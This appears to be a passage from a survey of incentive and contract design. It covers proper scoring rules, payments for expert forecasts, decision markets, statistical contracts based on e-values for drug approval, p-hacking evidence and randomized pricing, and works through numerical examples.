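| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

Each analyst does best by reporting her own belief. An analyst who believes *p* and reports *r* expects 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)². Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when *r* = *p*. An analyst who believes 0.7 expects 0.79 from an honest report and 0.04 less from reporting 0.5 or 0.9.

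A payment formula with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. The definition assumes that the expert is risk-neutral, meaning she cares only about the average payment. A risk-averse expert would move her report toward 0.5, where the payment is certain, as a later section explains. A rule is *strictly* proper if any other report earns less on average. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, note that a flat fee of $5 is also proper but gives the expert no reason to be accurate.

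Each row of the table is a bet on the subsidy, so the rule is a menu of bets, and the analyst reveals her belief by choosing one. Conversely, Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, show that any menu of contracts whose payments depend on an observed outcome can be rewritten as a proper scoring rule, by the same argument as the revelation principle. The bets separate the types much as the audit in the last section did, because analysts with different beliefs value the same payments differently.

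### Reading the payments off a curve

The analyst's choice can be shown on a graph with her probability that the government will renew along the bottom, from 0 to 1, and her expected payment up the side. Each bet is a straight line. The line for a report of 0.7 rises from 0.51 on the left edge, where she is sure that the government will not renew, to 0.91 on the right edge, where she is sure that it will. She chooses the bet whose line is highest at her belief. These highest points form the curve 1 − *p* + *p*², which falls from 1 at either end to 0.75 in the middle. The line for 0.7 touches the curve at 0.7, at a height of 0.79, and lies below it everywhere else, so it is the curve's tangent at that point.

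The principal can also start from the curve, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes. The principal chooses any curve that bends upward (a *convex* function) and draws its tangent at the reported probability. The tangent's heights at the two edges of the graph are the payments. A tangent to such a curve never rises above it, so no bet is worth more to the analyst than the one she gets by reporting her true belief. If part of the curve is straight, all the reports along that part lead to the same bet and she has no reason to prefer the honest one, so strict properness requires a curve with no straight parts.

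John McCarthy announced this result in 1956, writing that "any convex function of a set of probabilities may serve". As *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) recounts, he left out the proofs, and Leonard Savage proved a version in 1971. Different convex functions give different payment rules. The logarithmic rule, for example, pays the logarithm of the probability that the expert gave to what happened, so an expert who gave that outcome zero probability would owe an infinite sum. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) finds the same convex structure in menus based on statistical tests, which the next section covers.

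### Paying for the study behind the forecast

So far the analyst has not had to pay for the information behind her belief. Suppose instead that her belief starts at 0.5, and that a study would move it to either 0.7 or 0.3 with equal probability. She expects a score of 0.75 without the study and 0.79 with it, whatever the result. If the study costs her $100, the company has to multiply the payments by at least 100/0.04 = 2,500 for the increase in her expected payment to cover that cost.

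Under the quadratic rule, a study raises the expert's expected score by the average squared change in her belief, here 0.2² = 0.04. Small discoveries are therefore expensive to encourage. A study that moved her belief by only 0.1 in either direction would raise her expected score by 0.01, so if it also cost $100, the payments would have to be four times as large to cover that cost.

At a scale of 2,500, the company pays $1,975 on average to get a $100 study, because the analyst could get $1,875 by reporting 0.5 without doing the study. The company could charge her a fixed fee of $1,875 to take part. She would then gain $400 when her forecast leaned the right way and lose $600 when it leaned the wrong way, which averages to a gain of $100, just enough to cover the study. But few analysts would agree to a contract that might leave them owing their client $600. Economists often rule out such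 contracts by assuming *limited liability*, meaning that the agent never has to pay the principal.

Papireddygari and Waggoner work out the cheapest rule under limited liability when the principal knows what the study might find. The rule's curve has a sharp point at the belief the expert holds before studying. In this example the curve is a V with its tip at 0.5, which amounts to offering the analyst a choice between two bets, one that pays $500 if the government renews the subsidy and one that pays $500 if it doesn't. An analyst who skips the study expects $250 from either bet. One who does the study expects $350, and the extra $100 covers the study's cost. The company now pays $350 instead of $1,975. The remaining $250 is profit for the analyst. It resembles the supplier's information rent, because the company must leave it to her to keep her from merely pretending to have studied.

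The pointed rule fails if the company is wrong about the analyst's initial belief. Suppose she already thinks the chance of renewal is 0.8, and the study would move her estimate to 0.9 or 0.7. She would bet on renewal whatever she found, so she wouldn't do the study. The quadratic rule would still reward her a little for doing it. *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification* (2025) considers a principal who can see which research method the expert uses but not its cost to the expert, and who finds the best rule by trying different ones over many rounds.

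### Experts who also choose, and experts of unknown skill

Economists have studied such contracts since the 1980s, often under the name of delegated expertise. Many of the experts in this literature do more than forecast. Lambert (1986), in *Executive Effort and Selection of Risky Projects*, considers an executive who must work to learn how profitable various projects are and then pick one. The executive and the principal sometimes disagree about which project is best, and the firm takes on too many risky projects or too few, depending on the circumstances. Demski and Sappington (1987), in *Delegated Expertise*, identifies a general tension between getting an expert to study and getting the expert to use the findings in the principal's interest. For instance, a bonus for very large profits may encourage the expert to do research but also to gamble.

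The principal may not know how good the expert is, either. In *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (Osband, 1989), a forecaster can make an estimate more precise at a constant cost per unit of precision, but the principal cannot verify the cost or the precision. Osband found that offering a menu that sorts forecasters by expertise tends to be worth much less than making several forecasters compete.

All these contracts require the principal to know a lot about what the expert might do. Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Effort* examines what a principal can guarantee when it knows only some of the agent's options. Suppose the principal knows of one action that costs the agent 10 and produces 90 on average, and offers the agent a third of whatever is produced. The agent can make 30 − 10 = 20 from the known action, so it will take an unknown one only if that also leaves it at least 20. Either way,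 the agent's average pay is at least 20. The principal keeps twice what it pays the agent, so it makes at least 40 on average, whatever else the agent can do.

For experts, the best guarantee comes from a variation on this share, which Carroll (2019), in *Robust incentives for information acquisition*, calls a restricted-investment contract. Suppose the energy company can build a large solar farm, worth 100 if the government renews the subsidy and 0 if it doesn't; build a small one, worth 80 with the subsidy and 40 without it; or sell the site for 50. The expert names the best of the three, and the company does it. The expert also names the best option from a shorter list, perhaps only the small farm and the sale. The expert's pay is a share of what this second choice would have earned, with an adjustment that depends on the government's decision.

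The shorter list saves money because it lets the company deduct more before working out the expert's share. The company deducts a fixed amount to avoid paying the expert for profits that any choice would have brought. Limited liability means that the deduction can't exceed the worst payoff on the list. If the government ends the subsidy, the worst payoff is 0 with the large farm on the list and 40 without it, so the shorter list lets the company deduct 40 instead of nothing.

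### When the forecast decides what happens

Carroll's contract relies on the company finding out what the government did, regardless of what the company built. Often, though, a principal sees only how the chosen option turned out. Suppose the company will build a solar farm or a wind farm, whichever the expert thinks is more likely to make a profit. The company will never learn how the other farm would have done, so it pays her by the quadratic rule for her forecast about the farm it builds.

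Suppose the expert believes that solar has a 0.6 chance of making a profit and wind only 0.1. If she says so, the company builds solar and her expected score is 0.76. If she instead claims that solar has no chance and reports her true forecast for wind, the company builds wind and her expected score rises to 0.91. She scores higher by steering the company to a farm that is very likely to lose money, because its failure is easier to predict. Her lie about solar doesn't lower her score, because the company never builds solar and so never tests that forecast.

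Experts who forecast in sequence can also profit from misreporting. In a *decision market*, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, experts take turns revising a public forecast for each option, and each is paid for how much they improve the previous forecast for the option eventually chosen. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the current forecast chance of a profit is 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports both beliefs truthfully, the company builds wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she reports her true forecast for solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company builds solar, and she expects to earn 1/9 for correcting the solar forecast under the payment rule used here.

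Chen and colleagues prove that no payment formula for a decision market makes honesty strictly best unless every option has some chance of being tried. If two experts disagree only about an option that the company is certain to reject, any given report would earn both of them the same amount on average, so no formula can give each of them a reason to report her own belief.

### Random decisions and other repairs

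The company can therefore make the forecasts honest by choosing partly at random. It might build the farm with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, then divide the score by the probability of the choice it made. A forecast about the less likely farm is then scored only one time in twenty, but its score is multiplied by twenty. On average, the expert earns what she would if the company built both farms and scored both forecasts, so she gains nothing by steering the company's choice. Chen and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question only if any question might be graded and the rarely graded ones carry more weight.

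Because of the random choice, the company sometimes builds the wrong farm. If a profitable farm is worth $1 million and an unprofitable one nothing, the company loses an average of 0.05 × (0.6 − 0.1) × $1 million, or $25,000. Cutting the random choice to 1% reduces that loss to $5,000 but raises the largest possible payment to the expert. At a scale of 2,500, that payment is $50,000 when the unlikely farm has a 5% chance of being built and $250,000 when it has a 1% chance. Chen, Kash and colleagues show in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that the worst-case payment grows without limit as the random choice becomes rarer. Commitment is again a problem too. They doubt that anyone would believe the promise to choose at random, since a manager who has just learned which of two job candidates is better won't want to hire the other one.

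A company with a single expert can avoid randomness by selling her a stake in the project. Suppose it offers a hundred shares in whichever farm she recommends, each paying $1 if the farm makes a profit. The first share costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on up to $1. If she recommends solar, she buys 60 shares for $18.30 and gets back $36 on average, an expected profit of $17.70. If she recommends wind, she buys only ten and expects to make 45 cents. She therefore recommends solar, and the number of shares she buys reveals that she gives it a 0.6 probability of making a profit. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* shows that, apart from some special cases, every payment scheme that makes an expert recommend the best option amounts to giving or selling her shares in this way.

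The expert loses $18.30 if the solar farm fails. Giving her a few shares for free would avoid that loss and still make her recommend the better farm, but the company would no longer learn how likely she thinks a profit is. When profits can take many values, even selling her shares reveals only her estimate of the average profit. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the company cannot also reward her for accurately predicting the risk, or the chance of a particular outcome, without again tempting her to recommend options that are easy to predict. With several experts, the company must also stop them from betting against the project, because otherwise an expert could profit by recommending a bad project.

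Another solution is to make experts compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) has two or more experts forecast every option and pays each according to how far she outscores the others. The company takes the most favorable forecast it receives for each option and then picks the best option. Suppose two experts both believe 0.6 for solar and 0.1 for wind. They tie if both are honest. If one claims that solar has no chance, the company still builds solar because of the other's forecast, and she scores 0.40 against her rival's 0.76. If she instead forecasts 0.9 for wind, the company builds wind, and she scores 0.27 against 0.91. An expert also gains nothing by steering the company toward a predictable option, because doing so helps her rival's score as much as her own. Hudson proves that in any equilibrium the company chooses the option it would prefer if it knew what the experts know.

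*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists further repairs. One is to ask about something the company will observe whatever it decides. For example, the company might ask for next year's average wind speed at the site and work out the profits itself. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) develops this approach. Another repair is for experts who have their own stake in the decision. An expert who would make $300 if the company chose wind will lean toward wind under any ordinary scoring rule. In 2012 Boutilier proposed compensating such experts, here by paying $300 if the company chooses solar. To do this, the company must know what the expert stands to gain.

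Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, ran two online experiments to see how often people exploit the flaw. They used two urns, each holding 100 balls, of which either 32 or 68 were black. Participants knew the contents and traded in two markets, one for each urn, whose prices forecast the chance of drawing a black ball. Manipulation occurred only when a participant traded alone and the prices determined, or almost determined, which urn the experimenters would draw from. It disappeared when the market had a second trader. Choosing the urn partly at random led to more wrong choices than following the prices, although in theory it should have helped.

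Participants earned about $2.50 for a session of around 15 minutes, so they had little reason to look for subtle strategies. Steering is also safe when a trader is certain to move last, and with a second trader present, participants did not have that certainty. The results are therefore more reassuring about busy markets than about a company that relies on one well-paid adviser.

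## Contracts that pay according to test results

The payments in the last section depended on events outside the expert's control, such as a government's decision about a subsidy. When the agent's hidden knowledge is about its own product, the principal can demand a test and reward the agent according to the result. A drug company, for example, usually knows more about its new drug than the regulator does, and it pays for the clinical trials that the regulator relies on. The approval rule therefore influences which drugs companies test, as well as which ones reach patients.

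*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a trial costs the company $10 million. Useless drugs pass the trial 5% of the time and effective drugs 80% of the time. If approval brings a profit of $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless expects to receive 5% of that, or $5 million. This is less than the trial costs, so the company does better to drop the drug. If approval brings $1 billion, the same company expects to receive $50 million and gains $40 million on average by running the trial.

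Suppose there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and a trial passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. When approval is worth $1 billion, companies test them all. On average, one useless drug passes for every 0.8 effective ones, so 1/1.8, or 56%, of approved drugs are useless. When approval is worth $100 million, the trial's error rates are the same, but companies that know their drugs are useless don't test them, so every approved drug works.

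### Setting the error rate by cost and profit

*An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) models a regulator that commits to a test and a company that knows the quality of its product and decides whether to pay for a trial. A company with a useless product stays out if its chance of approval, multiplied by the profit from approval, is less than the cost of the trial. The regulator should therefore keep the chance of approving a useless product just below the cost of the trial divided by the profit. In the drug example, where a trial costs $10 million, the limit is 10% when approval is worth $100 million and 1% when it is worth $1 billion.

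This gives a reason for an odd feature of ordinary hypothesis testing, which first limits the chance of a false approval and only then tries to approve as many good products as possible. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014), an earlier version of the argument, points out that this practice is hard to justify if companies submit the same products whatever the rule. A regulator preparing for the worst case would then approve nothing. One that wanted to minimize its largest possible regret would approve any product with a favorable result, however narrow the margin, which means an error rate of 50%. To arrive at 5%, it would have to weigh the harm from a bad approval about 102 times as heavily as an equal benefit forgone. But if a strict test deters companies from submitting bad products, even a very cautious regulator can approve some products.

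Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, a lecture on the same work, puts industry averages into the formula. The last and largest stage of trials cost $119.2 million on average, and approval was worth about $802 million, so the limit for a typical drug is 14.9%. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earned about 5.5 times as much, which lowers their limit to 2.7%. A 5% test would deter a company with a useless drug if approval were worth the typical amount, but not if it were worth as much as approval of a bestseller, because a 5% chance of approval would then bring in $221 million on average. These figures are rough because Tetenov had no data on individual drugs, and the $802 million is the average research spending per approved drug, which an earlier study had found to be about equal to average profits.

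Tetenov's regulator doesn't need to know how many bad ideas companies have, which would be hard to find out. If the rule works, companies don't take bad products to trial, so the regulator's records don't show how many bad products a looser rule would attract. A larger sample of the same records wouldn't help here either.

A regulator that has an estimate of the share of bad ideas should set a somewhat looser threshold than full deterrence requires. Loosening the threshold slightly draws in extra products that are only slightly worse than the existing treatment, so approving a few of them does little harm, and every good product gets a better chance of approval. Tetenov proves that such a regulator's threshold is always looser than the full-deterrence threshold, although the two converge as the estimated share of bad ideas approaches 100%.

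Like menus, deterrence depends on commitment. If only good drugs reach a trial, the regulator knows a drug is good before it sees any data and will be tempted to approve it even after a disappointing result. Companies that foresee this have no reason to hold back their useless drugs.

### Rewards as e-values

Approval is an all-or-nothing reward, but a regulator could vary the reward with the strength of the evidence, for example by capping the company's profit from the drug. Bates and colleagues call the general arrangement a *statistical contract*. The principal announces a menu of reward formulas. The agent decides whether to pay for the trial and, if it does, picks a formula before seeing any data. The reward is then calculated from the trial result using that formula, and it can't be negative.

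Statisticians call the assumption that a product is useless the *null hypothesis*. An *e-value* is a nonnegative function of the data whose expected value is at most one whenever the null hypothesis is true. It resembles the payout on a $1 bet against the null hypothesis, at odds that are no better than fair if the hypothesis is true. A payout of $20 is strong evidence against the hypothesis, because the chance of a payout of $20 or more is at most one in twenty if the product is useless.

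Bates and colleagues show that companies with useless products cannot expect to profit exactly when every reward on the menu, divided by the cost of the trial, is an e-value. Let *C* be the cost of the trial and *f*(*X*) the reward for data *X*. A company with a useless product makes E[*f*(*X*)] − *C* on average. This is zero or less exactly when E[*f*(*X*)/*C*] is at most one, which is the definition of an e-value. The condition must hold for every formula on the menu and every kind of useless product, because a company can choose any formula that gives it an expected profit.

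In the drug example, a profit of $100 million is ten times the cost, and a useless drug earns it 5% of the time. The average ratio of profit to cost is 0.5, so the reward passes the test. With a profit of $1 billion, the average ratio is 5, so the reward fails. The highest profit that passes is $200 million.

A reward that depends on the strength of the evidence can also pass. Suppose a trial costs $10 million and has three possible results. The *likelihood ratio* of a result is its chance if the drug is effective divided by its chance if the drug is useless. The regulator sets the reward at $10 million times that ratio.

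| Result | Chance if useless | Chance if effective | Likelihood ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | $2.5 million |
| Good | 16% | 40% | 2.5 | $25 million |
| Excellent | 4% | 40% | 10 | $100 million |

A company with a useless drug receives $10 million on average and breaks even. (Paying slightly less would give it a definite reason to stay out.) A company with an effective drug receives $50.5 million on average.

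If the menu contains every reward that passes the test, the company with the effective drug can do better. The menu limits what a useless drug could earn to $10 million on average, and the company can divide that budget among the three results as it likes. A dollar promised for either a good or an excellent result is worth 40 cents to the company on average, but it uses up 16 cents of the budget for a good result and only 4 cents for an excellent one. The company therefore puts the whole budget on the excellent result, which then pays $250 million, and it receives $100 million on average.

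Now suppose no reward can exceed $50 million. The company asks for $50 million after an excellent result, which uses $2 million of the budget, and spends the remaining $8 million on the same reward after a good result. In effect, it has chosen a test that 20% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones pass. The 20% is the $10 million cost divided by the $50 million maximum reward.

The same reasoning applies to any trial with a largest reward *R*. The company chooses which results earn the reward, starting with those that have the highest likelihood ratios and adding others until a useless drug would have a *C*/*R* chance of winning it. This is a likelihood-ratio test, and no other test with the same error rate is more likely to approve an effective drug. The company therefore picks the test a well-informed statistician would pick at the error rate in Tetenov's formula. The regulator needs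 to know how useless drugs perform in trials, but not how this drug will perform if it works.

Bates and colleagues also prove that menus of e-values, scaled up by the cost, are the ones that give the regulator the best worst-case outcome. In the worst case every company has a useless product, so the best possible outcome is that none of them enters. Any other menu would attract some of them. But refusing every drug achieves the same worst-case outcome, so the regulator can't decide how generous to be from this result alone.

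A second result is that the largest menu of e-values is best when the regulator's utility is linear, meaning that its benefit from an effective drug grows in proportion to the reward. Adding an e-value to the menu attracts no useless products, and a company with an effective product will choose the new one only if it raises the average reward, which the regulator also wants.

Linear utility is a strong assumption here. In the example, the company chooses a test that only 40% of effective drugs pass when the cap is $250 million, and one that 80% pass when the cap is $50 million. The company prefers the higher cap because it earns an average of $100 million instead of $40 million. A regulator that mainly wants effective drugs to reach patients would prefer the lower cap.

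### Three approval rules

Bates and colleagues apply this reasoning to three simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approval rules, assuming a trial costs $50 million. A company with a useless drug breaks even on average when the profit from approval equals the trial's cost divided by the drug's chance of passing. The table gives this break-even profit for each rule. The 2.5% rate corresponds to a conventional two-sided 5% test, because half of that test's false alarms suggest that the drug does harm.

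| Rule | Chance a useless drug passes | Break-even profit | Average result if approval is worth $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial at 5% | 5% | $1 billion | Gain of $450 million |
| One trial at 2.5% | 2.5% | $2 billion | Gain of $200 million |
| Two trials, each at 2.5% | 0.0625% | $80 billion | Loss of $44 million |

Requiring a second trial has a much larger effect than halving the error rate of a single trial. The FDA has traditionally asked for two convincing trials, though it sometimes accepts one along with other evidence. The table suggests that this exception matters most for potential bestsellers. Requiring two trials also rejects more of the drugs that work. If an effective drug passes each trial 80% of the time, it passes both only 64% of the time.

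The table assumes that the $50 million covers all the company's remaining costs, including the second trial under the strictest rule. If each trial cost $50 million and the company ran the second only after passing the first, the break-even profit would be $82 billion. The table also assumes that a useless drug, once approved, earns as much as an effective one, although doctors may stop prescribing a drug that doesn't work. Real reviewers also weigh safety and trial quality, so a useless drug faces obstacles that the table leaves out. The company in the table knows that its drug is useless, whereas real companies are often unsure.

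### Companies that are unsure or cautious

A test that deters every company that knows its drug is useless may still attract many useless drugs from companies that are unsure. In the original example, with a profit of $100 million, the company needs a 10% chance of approval to cover the cost of the trial. If it thinks the drug is useless with probability *q*, its chance of approval is 0.05*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*), which is at least 10% when *q* is at most 93.3%. A company can therefore be more than 90% sure that its drug is useless and still expect to profit from testing it. If every company were at that limit, 46.7% of approved drugs would be useless.

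*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) derives this limit in general and proves that a regulator with the same information can't guarantee a lower one. In this example, a regulator that wanted at most 5% of approved drugs to be useless, whatever the trial's power to detect effective ones, would have to set the error rate at about 0.55% instead of 5%.

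The limit also lets the regulator infer from a company's decision to enter that its drug has at least a 6.7% chance of being effective, without asking how confident the company is, because a company with a lower chance would have stayed out. In one of Shi and colleagues' numerical examples, a tenth of the companies think their product has a 30% chance of being useless, and the rest put the chance at 80%. No company enters until the error rate reaches about 16%. At about 32%, the less confident companies enter too, and the share of useless products among those approved rises sharply.

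Shi and colleagues also consider companies that dislike risk, as most do to some degree. Suppose approval is worth $300 million, the trial costs $10 million and a useless drug passes 5% of the time. A company that cares only about average profit will test a drug it knows to be useless, because the expected revenue of $15 million exceeds the cost of the trial. A common model of caution assumes that a company cares about the logarithm of its wealth. Under this model, a company with $20 million needs a 20% chance of approval before it runs the trial, but one with $1 billion needs only 3.8%, so only the larger company would test the useless drug. A regulator can therefore set a looser threshold when companies are cautious, but less so when they are large compared with the cost of a trial.

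### Getting an honest claim

Keeping useless products out doesn't ensure that the other companies describe their products truthfully. Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, considers a buyer who wants both. A developer offers a technology that may improve average performance. Before the trial, the developer states how large the improvement is, and this claim determines which reward formula applies.

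A natural choice is to base the reward on the likelihood ratio for the claimed improvement. Suppose the trial gives one measurement *x*, which varies around the true improvement with a standard deviation of 1. For a claim of *m*, the likelihood ratio is exp(*mx* − *m*²/2). This is an e-value, so a developer with a useless technology can't expect to profit. But if the true improvement is μ, the ratio averages exp(*m*μ), so any developer whose technology works can increase its expected reward by claiming a larger improvement.

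A developer that exaggerates its claim is less likely to recover the cost of the trial, but it earns much more when it does. If the true improvement is 1, a developer that claims 1 recovers at least the cost of the trial 69% of the time. One that claims 3 does so 31% of the time, but its average reward is more than seven times as large.

Ramdas's solution rewards the developer when the measurement lands close to its claim and takes something away when the measurement lands close to zero. With one choice of settings, the reward is the cost of the trial multiplied by

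1 + 0.9[exp(−(*x* − *m*)²/2) − exp(−*x*²/2)].

The table compares the two menus for a $10 million trial of a technology whose true improvement is 1.

| Claimed improvement | Average profit, likelihood-ratio menu | Average profit, Ramdas's menu |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $6.5 million | $1.0 million |
| 1 | $17.2 million | $1.4 million |
| 2 | $63.9 million | $0 |
| 3 | $190.9 million | −$2.6 million |

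Only the first bracketed term depends on the claim, and its average is largest when the claim equals the true improvement, around which the measurements cluster. Proper scoring rules use the same principle. A developer with a useless technology loses money whatever it claims, because its measurements cluster at or below zero.

The honest claim is still best even if the developer doesn't know how noisy the measurements are. If the standard deviation is twice as large, the developer's average profit falls to about $0.4 million, but no other claim would earn more. The likelihood-ratio menu has a further weakness if the developer also reports the noise. A developer with a useless technology could claim an improvement of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, when the standard deviation is really 2, and receive about 4.5 times the cost of the trial on average.

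To make honesty the developer's best choice, Ramdas's menu pays small rewards even when the evidence is strong. Ramdas therefore adds a second reward that depends on the data but not on the claim, so the developer still does best to be honest. This reward grows with the number of measurements above zero. If ten out of ten are above zero, it pays about 186 times the amount assigned to it.

Ramdas also asks how well such menus work when measurement errors aren't bell-shaped. Suppose performance can't be negative, and the buyer wants technologies whose average performance exceeds 1. With a single measurement, any reward formula that leaves no money needlessly unpaid must rise in a straight line with the measurement. Every developer above the threshold then chooses the steepest line, so the buyer can't tell from their choices how good their technologies are. With two independent measurements,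 the buyer can also base rewards on the two results multiplied together, which on average equals the square of the technology's average performance. Developers' choices then differ.

This last menu gives developers only a weak incentive to be honest, though. In a $10 million trial, a developer whose true performance is 2 can expect a profit of about $22.1 million from an honest claim, and only about $65,000 less from claiming 3. A small commercial advantage from the bigger claim would outweigh that difference.

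Ramdas proves that if performance can be negative without limit, no menu can both keep useless technologies from being profitable and guarantee a profit to those that work. Consider a technology that gains 1 in 99.9% of cases and loses 999 in the rest. Its average improvement is zero, but a trial of 100 cases has a nine in ten chance of including no losses, and the technology then looks the same as one that always gains 1. A menu that makes this technology unprofitable can therefore pay very little for one that does always gain 1, and the most it can pay falls towards zero as the losses become rarer and larger. To offer a menu that does both, the buyer has to know in advance how bad the worst case can be.

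### Experiments that can stop early

Real trials often produce results in stages, and a company may want to stop as soon as they look good. Tetenov notes that repeating a trial doesn't help a company with a useless product if every attempt costs the full amount, because each attempt loses money on average. The argument fails if further attempts are free. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing a test, and the company pays $10 million once to run the test on up to five separate batches of patients, stopping at the first success. The drug's chance of passing at least once is 22.6%. If approval is worth $100 million, the company gains $12.6 million on average, instead of losing $5 million as it would with a single test.

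Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend statistical contracts to this situation by replacing the e-value with an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence that is an e-value whenever the company decides to stop. Suppose a trial compares pairs of patients, and a useless drug beats the placebo in half of the pairs. The measure starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 each time the drug wins and by 0.5 each time it loses. For a useless drug, the gains and losses balance out on average, so no rule for when to stop can produce an expected profit. For a drug that wins 70% of the time, the measure grows by an average of 20% with each pair.

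Chugg and colleagues prove that if the company receives its reward only when the trial ends, useless products are unprofitable under every stopping rule if and only if the reward, divided by the entry cost, is an e-process. But a company may need money, or permission to sell to some patients, before then. The principal can't reward the company whenever the evidence reaches a new high, because a useless drug can have a lucky start and the company would keep what it had already received.

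The solution is to pay fixed amounts when the evidence reaches set milestones. The evidence for a useless drug has at most a 1/*a* chance of ever reaching level *a*, so a payment at that level costs the principal, on average, at most 1/*a* of the amount. With an entry cost of $10 million, the principal could pay $16 million when the evidence reaches 2, $4 million at 4 and $8 million at 8. For a useless drug, these payments cost on average at most $8 million, $1 million and $1 million, which adds up to the entry cost. Payments of $2 million, $4 million and $64 million use the same budget but favor companies that go on to produce strong evidence.

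A company can also choose how boldly to bet on its drug at each stage, for example by picking larger or smaller multipliers. Chugg and colleagues simulated this choice for a product that succeeds 70% of the time, compared with at most 50% for a useless one. For a patient company, a simple fixed bet earned at least 98% of the best possible amount. For a company that valued money 10% less each round it waited, the usual bet, which maximizes the long-run growth of the evidence, earned only 63% of the best possible amount when most of the budget went to the last milestone.

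In this contract the company pays once, at the start. Bates and colleagues had earlier described a version in which each stage has its own cost and the company can withdraw part of its reward along the way, but the number of stages must be fixed in advance. Chugg and colleagues describe other recent work on a principal that subsidizes part of the experiment, and on contracts for AI services that use similar tests. A later section covers these AI contracts.

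### What the principal must be able to check

All these contracts require the principal to know what the trial costs the agent. If the regulator bases its rewards on a cost of $10 million but the company can run the trial for $4 million, the company can make an average profit of up to $6 million on a useless drug. The company therefore has a reason to overstate the cost, like the suppliers who claimed to be expensive, so Tetenov's regulator demands proof of what the company spent. Companies may also choose among trials that differ in cost and precision, and Tetenov leaves open whether the regulator should then discourage some designs.

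Costs also determine how strict the regulator should be when one trial tests several claims. Suppose a $10 million trial tests a drug for five diseases, and approval for each is worth $100 million. At an error rate of 5% per disease, a useless drug brings in $25 million on average, more than the trial costs. The regulator therefore has to lower the limit on the error rate from 10%, which is low enough for a single disease, to 2%. But if each disease requires another $10 million of research, 10% is still low enough. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus conclude more generally that dividing the error rate by the number of claims, a standard statistical correction, is right when all the costs are fixed, and that no correction is necessary when costs rise in proportion to the number of claims.

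The guarantees also assume that the agent can't tamper with the data. Ramdas requires a verifiable experiment and calls strategic manipulation "arguably impossible to handle". A well-chosen threshold gives some protection against *p-hacking*, which means changing the sample size or reporting results selectively until one looks significant. But *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) notes that this protection holds only to the extent that collecting data is expensive. A company spends almost nothing on another attempt if it can reanalyze data it already has or quietly drop an unfavorable outcome.

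There is some evidence that this happens in drug trials. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, in *P-hacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results*, examined results that companies and researchers had reported to the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. They found no general bunching around the 5% threshold, but the number of results from small companies' late-stage trials did jump there. Those companies could have altered their data or left out disappointing results, and the jump doesn't show that any of the drugs were useless. But even a small increase in a useless drug's chance of passing can make it profitable to test. In the original example, with a profit of $100 million, manipulation that raised that chance from 5% to 12% would turn the company's average loss of $5 million into a gain of $2 million.

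## How each side hedges against what the other may know

The buyer who designed a menu for suppliers knew the odds that a supplier was low-cost, and used those odds to decide how much rent was worth paying. A principal that doesn't know the odds can *hedge* instead, which means limiting its loss whatever the other party knows. The menus of e-values in the last section are an example, because they protect the regulator even if every company has a useless product.

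Suppose a seller (the principal) has one item and knows only that the customer values it between 1 and 4. A price of 1 always leads to a sale but brings in only 25% of the value if the customer would have paid 4. Any higher price earns nothing from a customer who values the item below that price. No fixed price therefore guarantees the seller more than 25% of the customer's value.

The seller can guarantee 41.9% by drawing the price at random. It charges 1 with probability 1/(1 + ln 4), or 0.419, and otherwise picks a price *p* between 1 and 4 with density 0.419/*p*, which makes high prices less likely than low ones. A customer with value *v* buys if the price is *v* or less. A sale at price *p* brings in *p*, which cancels the *p* in the density, so every price between 1 and *v* adds equally to the average revenue. The total is

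0.419 + 0.419(*v* − 1) = 0.419*v*,

or 41.9% of the customer's value, whatever that value is.

No other pricing rule guarantees more. Suppose the customer's value is 4 with probability 0.419 and otherwise lies between 1 and 4 with density 0.419/*v*. Every price from 1 to 4 then earns 41.9% of the customer's value on average, so no mixture of prices can guarantee a larger share. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) gives this proof for values between 1 and any upper limit *h*, where the guarantee is 1/(1 + ln *h*). If values can be as high as 100, the random price guarantees 17.8% and a fixed price guarantees 1%. *Robust Auction Design with Support Information* (2023) shows that only the ratio of the highest value to the lowest matters, so a range of $50 to $200 also gives 41.9%.

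The random price is equivalent to a menu. A customer with a value of 2 gets the item 71% of the time and pays 0.84 on average. Instead of drawing a price at random, the seller could offer a menu of chances to get the item, including a 71% chance for 0.84, with the payment due whether or not the customer wins it.

| Customer's value | Chance of getting the item | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.9% | 0.42 |
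| 2 | 71.0% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 87.9% | 1.26 |
| 4 | 100% | 1.68 |

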